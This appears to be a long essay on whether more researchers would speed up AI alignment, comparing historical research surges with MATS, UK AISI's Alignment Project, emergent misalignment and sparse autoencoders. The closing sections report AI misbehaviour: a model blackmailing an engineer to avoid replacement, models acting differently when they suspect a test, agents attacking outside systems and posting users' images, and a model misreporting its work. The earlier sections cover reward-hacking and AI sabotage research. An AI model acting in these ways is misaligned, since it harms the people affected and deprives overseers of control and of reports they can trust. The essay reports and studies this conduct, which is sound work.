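The group's first phase cut the limit 15,000-fold and Maynard cut it less than eightfold, but this comparison overstates the group's relative contribution. Its first gains came from reading two pages of Zhang's 56-page paper. Maynard also used his idea to prove a new result, that for any chosen number of primes, infinitely many clusters of that size fit within a bounded distance. His idea also removed the need for the new estimates that three of the five groups had been refining, at least for gaps between two primes.

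That work became useful again much later. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered the limit to 240 by combining estimates based partly on the group's with the older theorem that Maynard had used. Stadlmann expects more computing power to lower it further, so there may be more divisible work to do.

Some of the insights came from people working together. In the second phase, the group tried to lower the conditional limit, the one that holds if a certain conjecture is true, from Maynard's 12. That required a measure of the method's efficiency to exceed 2. The participants raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951. After several weeks they stumbled on a trick that raised it to 2.018. The conditional limit fell to 8 and later to 6. Polymath (2014), in *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*, showed that methods of this kind can't go below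 6, so more work of the same sort would not lower the limit further.

Maynard's proof could logically have come before Zhang's, because it used a theorem from the 1960s in place of Zhang's new estimates. According to Pintz (2014), in *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes*, a tool crucial to Zhang's proof had been public since February 2006, but Zhang did not think of using it until July 2012. Perhaps more people trying variations on the known methods in those six years would have found one of the proofs sooner. Zhang's success may still have helped Maynard by showing that the problem was worth another look.

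Other Polymath projects used the same format, with mixed results. The first reached its goal in about six weeks. Another, on finding large primes, produced only a modest partial result. Several made promising starts but stalled when nobody could get around the obstacles to their initial ideas, and people drifted away.

### What did wartime research speed up?

The United States organised most of its civilian war research through one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which grew out of a committee of eight people set up in June 1940. Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that OSRD had about 1,500 staff at its peak and spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. By October 1941, its research involved 78% of the country's top physicists.

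Radar became one of the largest American research programmes of the Second World War. A laboratory at MIT opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, was testing radar sets from the roof by January, and eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. The basic science was already familiar, and Britain had just supplied the missing component, the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves. Gross and Sampat describe the radar work as mostly sequential, with one improvement leading to the next. Managers considered splitting the laboratory among several universities but decided this would be less efficient. Many people can therefore speed up work that doesn't divide neatly, if they are in one place and the underlying science is sound.

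The penicillin programme comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same agency tried two ways of making the same drug. Natural penicillin is made by mould, and the problem was producing more of it. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat 425 patients a month at the start and nearly 650,000 at the end.

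To make synthetic penicillin, chemists first had to work out the structure of the molecule and then find a way to build it. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part, and some scientists promised results within months. The effort failed, and the agency closed the programme once the natural route had succeeded. Chemists did not achieve a complete synthesis until 1957. The comparison is imperfect because the synthetic programme also suffered from poor exchange of information with the British and a shortage of penicillin for tests. The programme may even have slowed the natural route, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug would make obsolete.

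In the malaria programme, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The search led to chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war but arrived too late for the troops. The troops instead took atabrine, which was already on sale before the war, once researchers had established in 1943 that it was safe and effective. Malaria cases fell sharply by 1944.

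These results overstate how well a surge works on an average problem, because the agency chose which problems to work on. Its director, Vannevar Bush, first asked whether a project would help win the current war, which is partly why he preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets. James Conant, another of its leaders, argued that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Gross and Sampat also warn that the surviving accounts come largely from people who had run the agency and had policies to promote.

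*America, Jump-started*, their companion study, found that the wartime contracts created clusters of technology firms and inventors that lasted until at least the 1970s.

### Is the 1971 cancer programme a fair counterexample?

People who doubt that money can buy discoveries often cite the "war on cancer". President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. According to *The US President's Cancer Panel*, the campaign that preceded it helped win bipartisan support for much larger funding. *Cancer research*, a critical essay on the war metaphor, says Nixon expected that enough money would bring huge gains within a decade.

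Researchers lacked much of the knowledge they needed. In *Changing the paradigm in the cancer war*, Cazap (2013) recalls that when he was a young doctor, the understanding of cancer was limited and the only drugs were cell poisons and a few hormones. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* recounts that in 1977 Benno Schmidt, who had helped to pass the Act, was asking Congress and the public for patience. Half a century later, cancer was still the second-leading cause of death in the United States, which *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* calls a "shocking reality check". *Over a century of cancer research* reports a consensus among critics that advances in cell biology had done little for patients.

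The harshest version of this isn't fair. Cancer's rank among causes of death also depends on how many people die of heart disease and how many live long enough to get cancer. Age-adjusted American cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since 1991, although much of that is because fewer people smoke. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* credits the Act with greatly promoting basic research and lists successes such as the leukaemia drug imatinib and the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

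Those successes took decades, however. American regulators approved imatinib in 2001 and the first HPV vaccine in 2006. For imatinib, researchers had to notice an abnormal chromosome in leukaemia patients (1960), discover that two chromosomes had swapped pieces (1973), identify the protein that the swap produces, and find a molecule that blocks it. The funding may well have shortened this process, but nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what would have happened without the Act. The evidence counts against Nixon's timetable more than against the spending, because the money helped to pay for the missing knowledge, but that knowledge took about three decades to become a drug.

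### What did the successful surges share?

| Effort | Goal | How people checked progress | Method at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Read 3 billion bases | Repeated readings of the same stretch | Known but expensive |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Prevent a disease | Trials lasting months | Largely known |
| Prime gaps, after Zhang | Lower one number | Reading the proof | Known |
| Natural penicillin | Make more of a drug | Measuring monthly output | Known on a small scale |
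| Synthetic penicillin | Build a molecule | Chemical tests | Unknown |
| Cancer | Cure many diseases | Trials lasting years | Mostly unknown |

The starting method distinguishes the successes from the other efforts better than any other column in the table. The synthetic penicillin effort had a clear goal and fairly cheap tests, but did not succeed on the timetable its supporters had promised.

Andrew Sutherland, who worked on the prime-gap project, credited its success to a famous problem, a clear goal with a number to measure progress, parts that were more or less independent, and a capable leader. He thought these factors were sufficient in this case but not necessarily needed in others.

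Alignment has no single measure of progress like the bound on gaps between primes, which mathematicians lowered to 246. Researchers can create a measure for part of the problem, such as how often an AI model deceives its user in a fixed set of test situations, and a large group could probably lower that rate quickly. But the bound on prime gaps is proved, whereas a model may learn to behave well in the test situations and not in others. In that case, the group would have made fast progress on a number that doesn't matter much.

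Some alignment work can be checked quickly. Testing a method on a current model may take only hours or days, but the results may not carry over to much more capable models. Theoretical work has a similar limit. Emmanuel Kowalski, a participant in the prime-gap project, checked every line of the long first paper and found only one minor mathematical mistake. Alignment theorists can check each other's proofs the same way, but a correct proof about an idealised agent doesn't show that the definitions fit a real AI system.

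Alignment falls furthest short on known methods. People know how to test models for bad behaviour and compare variations on existing training techniques, and a surge could speed up both. But nobody has a method that they can show will align systems more capable than people. If the missing knowledge is like the structure of penicillin or the biology of cancer, more researchers could still help to find it, but past cases suggest allowing decades for the search. Conant's advice would then be to add people to the conceptual work well before the deadline, because those who join in a crisis will mostly have to rely on existing knowledge.

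## Which alignment agendas can make use of more people?

Surges of people have worked best where somebody already knew the method, and some parts of alignment research come closer to that than others. Alignment researchers work on many agendas, each with its own view of the problem and its own methods. According to the *Methodology* page of a 2025 review of technical AI safety, the reviewers sorted one year's output into about 70 of them, from a tightly run project at Anthropic to an enormous area that nobody leads. For hiring purposes, five broad groups cover most of the differences:

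- In the theory of agents and optimisation, researchers study what it means for a system to have goals, and when training would produce such a system.
- In theoretical work on oversight, they design procedures for supervising AI systems more capable than people, and try to prove when the procedures work.
- In mechanistic interpretability, they take trained models apart to find out how they compute their answers.
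- In behavioural evaluations, they test what models do in chosen situations, such as when a model could get away with deceiving a user.
- In experiments on training, they find out what makes a model misbehave, often by training one to do so on purpose.

Nobody has measured most of the times involved, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Agenda | How soon people can check a result | How far the tasks split | Time before a newcomer is useful | What limits growth |
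|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents and optimisation | Days for a proof, perhaps years for whether its definitions fit real AI | Poorly | A year or more | People who can choose the right problem |
| Theoretical work on oversight | Days for a proof, months for some of its assumptions | Well, once somebody has stated the sub-problems | Months for a specialist in the right subject | People who can state the sub-problems |
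| Mechanistic interpretability | Hours or days for an experiment, much longer for whether the method is useful | Well | Weeks or months | Good tests of usefulness |
| Behavioural evaluations | Hours or days | Very well | Weeks | Access to new models, and doubt about what the results imply for later ones |
| Experiments on training | Days or weeks | Well | Weeks or months | Ideas for revealing experiments |

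This mostly agrees with Soares's rule of thumb that work is easier to divide among people the closer it is to observing present AI systems. Oversight theory is the main exception, because a mathematician can work on a well-stated problem without knowing the rest of the project.

Theoretical work can also be quick to check when it finds that an approach would fail. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reject an algorithm as soon as they can think of a plausible way it would eventually fail. This lets them consider many ideas quickly and rule out most of them on paper, though they accept that they may miss methods that depend on the structure of real models. Geoffrey Irving, who leads a new alignment nonprofit called Resolution, also values negative results. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him, companies could learn what to abandon from research showing that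 an approach faces a fundamental obstacle.

### Are research leads the shortage?

In a short memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) claimed that alignment research should be more parallel, that the main obstacle is a shortage of research leads, and that mentorship in a group of peers is the best way to produce more of them. He distinguished leads from contributors, who carry out set tasks.

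Like Soares, Kidd worried that the existing teams might not have enough serial time, but he concluded that the field should start more lines of research that would fail for different reasons. He also thought organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its research managers loses focus, so a larger field needs more leads.

Kidd argued that contributors are much easier to find than leads. Others can copy bootcamps that teach practical machine learning, such as MLAB and ARENA, because the bootcamps rely on ordinary machine-learning tutors rather than scarce alignment researchers. A lead has to understand which danger the work addresses and revise the plan when AI changes, with little reliable feedback on the quality of the work. Kidd called contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, apparently meaning that contributors speed up existing lines of work, while leads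 make it possible to start new ones.

The memo's evidence is a handful of examples. Redwood Research shrank partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. MIRI ended a long hiring freeze and took on five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Few new organisations had formed despite great interest in the field. These examples fit Kidd's explanation, but money was also short after the late 2022 collapse of FTX, whose founder had been a large donor. The British life-science laboratories provide better support, because the head of a group there contributed about as much as five other members.

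If Kidd is right, increasing the supply of leads also takes serial time. Suppose each lead can train one new lead every four years. The number of leads then grows by about 25% a year and doubles in a little over three years, no matter how many contributors apply or how much money funders offer. If it takes five years to become a lead and AGI is five years away, everyone who will lead a project before then is already in the field.

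Kidd returned to the subject in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post that he described as hot takes, written with help from ChatGPT. He acknowledged a conflict of interest because he helps run the training programme MATS. Applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing 1.5-fold a year, but the number of researchers MATS placed in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would grow only sixfold. He proposed giving founders more status and making it easier to start organisations.

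Several commenters on the post doubted that founders can be produced this way. One could think of hardly any alignment organisations that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder, and argued that experience matters because founders constantly make hard judgements and seldom learn whether they were right. Another pointed out that a normal start-up gets its feedback from customers, whereas an alignment nonprofit gets it from funders, AI companies and local prestige. A former recruiter for MIRI's workshops recalled that the person whose career he most clearly changed went on to build more capable AI at OpenAI.

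Funders have moved towards Kidd's position anyway. In 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives.

### What has MATS reported since?

MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors for a few months. By 2026 it had trained more than 500 people, and it reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. A tenth had co-founded an active AI safety start-up. If that rate holds, a cohort of 120 would produce about 12 founders.

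An earlier survey by MATS found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni answered. A later survey had 123 respondents, and according to an analysis of MATS data, successful alumni were more likely to reply. These figures don't show how many alumni would have worked on alignment without MATS, or how many can lead research.

Many people want to join. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose about 20-fold in three years. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort (MATS, 2026), and with about 120 places, roughly one in eighteen got in. For the previous winter, MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants, which is odd if the field is short of research leads, unless most of those applicants weren't yet able to lead.

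People disagree about whether the quality of participants has held up. Kidd said that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen steadily and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. A critic replied that the typical participant had become worse at thinking about the alignment problem, even if better at machine learning, and that more applicants would lower the acceptance rate regardless of quality. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had more very weak participants.

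Kidd's explanation was that mentors had shifted from theory to experiments. This shift matters more for Soares's argument than the dispute over quality does. Training programmes grow fastest in agendas where a newcomer can produce a paper in three months. A field that expands through these programmes will therefore gain many people who run experiments and few who work on long theoretical problems, regardless of the balance it needs.

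Resolution is taking the opposite approach to Kidd's small organisations. It merged with another research group, Timaeus, and had nearly 30 staff a few months after it started, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends partly on how well hiring goes. The base alone is about $3.6 million per person for a staff of 30, so whether Resolution can find suitable people is more uncertain than whether it can pay them.

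### Can somebody else divide the problem for specialists?

Outside specialists could join sooner if they didn't have to work out which problems matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to identify these problems for them using safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its researchers sketch the argument for a proposed alignment method, find the steps nobody can yet support, and offer those as separate problems.

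Their main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue and point out each other's errors so that a person can judge answers too hard to check alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. To argue that debate prevents this, a developer has to defend four claims:

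- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
- Being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

Each claim leads to narrower questions. The main difficulty with the rewards is that a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute it. Complexity theorists can work on this without knowing much about neural networks. The worry with the training is that a model might deliberately avoid trying actions that training would reinforce. Jacob Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, suggests that specialists in learning theory and in interpretability could each work on this separately. He wants to turn every gap into a well-defined problem so that the institute can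 fund as many attempts at it as possible.

Splitting a problem this way can make extra groups far more productive. Suppose the argument depends on solving four problems, and each attempt at one has a one in three chance of success.

| Independent attempts at each problem | Total attempts | Chance of solving a given problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | 12 | 70% | 25% |
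| 10 | 40 | 98% | 93% |

If ten groups each tried to do all four alone, they would also make 40 attempts, but the chance that at least one of them succeeded at all four would be only 12%. The gain comes from combining different groups' solutions, so it disappears if the solutions don't fit together.

UK AISI thinks existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, and that most of these problems don't depend on each other. But it concedes that the links between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, and that many of its listed problems aren't yet concrete enough to work on. One commenter on the agenda doesn't expect debate to work but still thought the sub-problems would be useful. The commenter also worried that notions such as systematic human error may be too broad to define before applying them.

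The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, similarly notes that definitions and constructions in cryptography develop together, and that proving something impossible may force people to restate the problem. If alignment works like that, results from one sub-problem will keep changing the others, and someone will have to divide the work again each time.

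UK AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million to fund this work. UK AISI grouped the questions by discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that specialists could find the relevant ones. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement* (2025), the Canadian partner's call for proposals, lists eleven areas, including information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economics and game theory, learning theory, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, and experiments on monitoring AI systems.

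UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and new partners raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In one funded project, economists at Yale and MIT, led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

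Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost roughly £18 million, at about £450,000 each. Some of them may have been weak, but this kind of work seems able to absorb more money, at least for a while. In February 2026 the institute planned another round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. It is too early to judge whether the first 60 projects will solve anything.

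### How did emergent misalignment move so quickly?

For *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were harmful or hostile, for example that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%.

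The team came across this while testing whether models can describe their own trained behaviour. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual result highly surprising. In a control experiment that later proved important, the harmful behaviour didn't spread if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class.

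| When (2025) | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| February | Betley, Tan and colleagues | Found that the harm spreads |
| June | Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using bad medical, financial and sports advice |
| June | Wang and colleagues at OpenAI | Traced it to internal features resembling a bad character, and reversed it with about 120 good examples |
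| July | Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic | Found directions inside models that track such traits, and used them to limit the change during training |
| October | Two groups, on the same day | Prevented much of it by asking for the bad behaviour during training |
| November | MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic | Found that it arises when models learn to cheat in realistic coding tasks, and reduced it |

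Inoculation prompting, the remedy published in October, means explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions. If the instructions ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests that the model is malicious, and the habit spreads less to ordinary conversations. In the November study, a one-line change like this cut the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time on the coding tasks.

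People could work in parallel because Betley's team published its data and test questions, and anyone could repeat the experiment in days on a small open model or through OpenAI's paid training service. Groups that wanted to explain the effect also didn't have to wait for groups that wanted to prevent it. The longest series of steps that had to be done in order was probably three or four, each taking a few months.

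Discovering the effect may have been the slow part. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which shows a weaker form of the effect, since August 2023, so people could have found it up to eighteen months earlier. More researchers trying odd experiments would have been more likely to stumble on it.

The remedies work on behaviour that researchers already know how to provoke. A developer who doesn't know what bad habit a model is picking up can't write the instruction that would contain it. Researchers succeeded quickly here, but on the part of the problem that people can observe now.

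### What did the rush into sparse autoencoders achieve?

Mechanistic interpretability also had a method that newcomers could learn quickly, the sparse autoencoder, but it was less successful. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. To address this, a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature means one thing.

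Two papers applied sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to one of its commercial models and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model talked about the bridge constantly. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released more than 400 for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total.

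Many researchers joined in. The method was clear, worked on small models and came with two measures to improve: how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the model's internal state and how few features it needed. Researchers developed many variants, and the scores got better.

Good evidence on whether the features were useful for safety came only in early 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks and found little consistent advantage. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives were better at steering what a model writes. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a basic classifier trained directly on the model's internal state, did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of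 request. Classifiers built from autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar kinds, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

Two of the DeepMind researchers had also worked on the study of 113 tasks, so the three findings aren't fully independent. The method has still had uses. Three months later, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find the bad-character features behind emergent misalignment. In an Anthropic exercise, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, with autoencoders among their tools. Researchers need examples of a concept to train a probe for it, so autoencoders may be more useful when they don't yet know what to look for. DeepMind itself released a new set of autoencoders for later Gemma models in December 2025.

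Linear probes were years older than sparse autoencoders, so a few people could have compared the two by mid-2024, once good autoencoders existed for reasonably large models. If a hundred people were working on autoencoders, a test that redirected half of them six months earlier would have taken one or two researcher-years and saved 25. Adding people improved the numbers quickly but didn't bring the decisive comparison any sooner. Research leads are supposed to notice such gaps, so the episode supports Kidd's view that contributors alone aren't enough. But some of the field's best-known leads had chosen this direction.

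### Could helpers speed up a single theorist?

Theorists working on a long chain of ideas can't hand over the next step, but other people might help them finish each step sooner. People who accept Soares's argument have suggested giving a theorist assistants for everything except thinking, including cooking and mowing the lawn, or an expert on call to answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. Others have suggested tutors in advanced mathematics, and small teams made up of a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager.

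Assistants could save a lot of time in some jobs. Surveys by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American universities and funding agencies, have found that academics spend over 40% of their federally funded research time on administration. If help cut this from 42% to 20%, the time left for research would rise by 38%, and one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take about 18 years. This assumes that progress depends on hours worked. Maynard solved his prime-gap problem after returning to ideas he had tried months earlier, and it isn't clear that an assistant could shorten that kind of pause. Theorists at alignment nonprofits may also have less paperwork for assistants to take over.

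There is some evidence that freedom helps good scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for long periods and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that these biologists published 39% more papers than similarly accomplished ones on ordinary government grants, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. But the institute picks people it expects to do well, and the comparison may not fully correct for that.

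Tutoring clearly speeds up learning when somebody already knows the material. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that students with a human tutor scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than students without one, enough to move an average student to roughly the 79th percentile. Grossmann gave Einstein similar help with mathematics. But a tutor needs to know which mathematics is relevant, and for alignment that may be the unsolved part. If a theorist spends four years of a 25-year project learning and a tutor halves the learning time, the project still takes 23 years.

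Waldinger found that scientists in Germany did not publish less after eminent colleagues left, so merely putting theorists in contact may not help much. In a memo, Kidd favours closer collaboration, such as teaming a theorist with an experimenter and someone good at explaining ideas, but gives no measurements.

Suitable partners are also rare. One researcher with academic experience estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent people with similar interests would make each other more productive on a new problem. By that estimate, ten newcomers, who form 45 possible pairs, have a 4% to 20% chance of including at least one good match. Fifty newcomers form 1,225 pairs, and the chance is at least 70%. A larger field might therefore help a solitary theorist by containing the right partner, provided the two meet and have time to find out that they work well together.

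The same researcher proposed starting a hundred or a thousand small mixed teams and expecting about 1% to succeed. At that rate, a hundred independent teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But running more teams in parallel doesn't speed up any one theorist. There seems to be no controlled trial of tutors, assistants or mixed teams for alignment theorists. Trying any of them with a few dozen people would cost far less than the field's existing grants.

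## Has alignment progress kept pace with the field's growth since 2020?

The alignment field has grown several-fold since 2020, so its record should give some idea of what adding researchers achieves. Using that record requires counting the researchers and measuring their progress, and both are hard to do.

### How many people work on alignment?

The most detailed public count of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, a category slightly wider than alignment. For 2025 he estimated 604, in 67 organisations. The curve he fitted to the years since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

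McAleese listed every organisation he could find and the year it started. He then guessed how many people there worked on safety, using its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. For past years, he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in his list, so he also counted 30 there in 2010, the year the company started. One reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world were doing such work then. McAleese's model had about 50, and he agreed this was too high.

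This assumption leaves out all growth inside organisations, so it understates how fast the field grew. In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that organisations start tiny and add the same number of people every year. The two assumptions give very different figures for 2020 when applied to his 2025 list.

| Assumption | People in 2020 | People in 2025 | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
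| Organisations were always their present size | 154 | 604 | × 3.9 | 31% |
| Organisations grew steadily from one person | about 80 | 604 | × 7.6 | 50% |

Estimates from the time were about 50 for 2020 and under 100 for 2021, which fits the second row better. So the field probably grew by much more than 21% a year after 2020.

The 2025 figure is probably too low as well. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but one reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese acknowledged that he might be missing many lab staff who work on safety some of the time. The list probably undercounts university researchers too. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had 18 technical staff, compared with 10 on the list, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

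Nobody seems to have published a full count of the field for 2026. The columnist Parmy Olson asked the large developers how many safety staff they employ, and when they declined to say, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searches LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their employees, including 119 at Anthropic. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but gave no figures.

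The 373 can't be compared with the 85 people McAleese listed at three of those companies, because Glass.ai also counted people who work on security or users' mental health, temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Definitions matter even more in *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research that puts more than 500 people "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs, which most developers do anyway to make their products usable. The technical field could have had 600 people in 2025, or well over a thousand if such work is included.

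A spring 2026 survey of training programmes projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships that year, over three times McAleese's 2025 count. But many fellowships last only a few months, and some fellows will leave the field.

### How much does the field publish?

Papers are easier to count than researchers. One public dataset covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. An AI model used each title and abstract to classify the paper under safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to each paper.

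| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, even without one of the three conferences. The multiple is so large partly because there were only nine papers in 2019. From 2020 to 2025, the number rose 29-fold, and safety papers' share of all papers rose between eight- and ninefold.

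Over the same five years, the number of researchers grew about four- to eightfold. If the extra researchers had caused the whole increase in papers, the duplication parameter would be between 1.7 and 2.5, which would mean that each newcomer made everyone else far more productive. More likely, the two counts cover different people. The dataset's creators searched the full text of the safety papers for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026. Most of the new papers come from machine-learning researchers whom McAleese's list leaves out.

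The dataset also misses a lot of alignment work, because researchers often publish in blog posts, reports and preprints. It contains only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to safely get useful work from an AI that may be trying to sabotage that work. The *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025* lists 22 outputs on that subject from one year. Its compilers say their review, too, mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about.

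Even a complete count of papers wouldn't measure progress. Researchers wrote many papers improving sparse autoencoders before anyone compared them properly with simpler methods. In the largest scientific fields, the central ideas can change more slowly as more papers are published. A count also gives a small benchmark improvement the same weight as a proof that a popular approach can't work. The dataset's creators considered scoring papers by their relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that AI models judge this poorly and people disagree about it.

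Current models that behave as their developers intend would be better evidence of progress. Understanding why they do so, in a way that also applies to far more capable systems, would be even stronger evidence.

### Do current models behave better?

Developers report their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a staged scenario in which the model learned from a company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

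Other results showed improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 reasoning model deceived users in 2.1% of its answers on a sample of realistic conversations, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet on almost every measure. It also thought this model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because it was more capable and could do more harm when it did misbehave. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has said that models across the industry become more aligned with each version, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

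Models may also behave better in tests because they recognise them as tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported low rates of misbehaviour, but in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the parts of its internal state linked to this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

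What models did outside the tests in 2026 looked worse. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other targets of OpenAI's agents:

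- Australia's public health insurance system
- a German coding forum
- a service that distributes packages for the programming language Ruby
- websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

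Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping early. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. This suggests that alignment might get worse even as the number of alignment researchers grows, partly because developers are asking for a harder combination of behaviours than in 2020.

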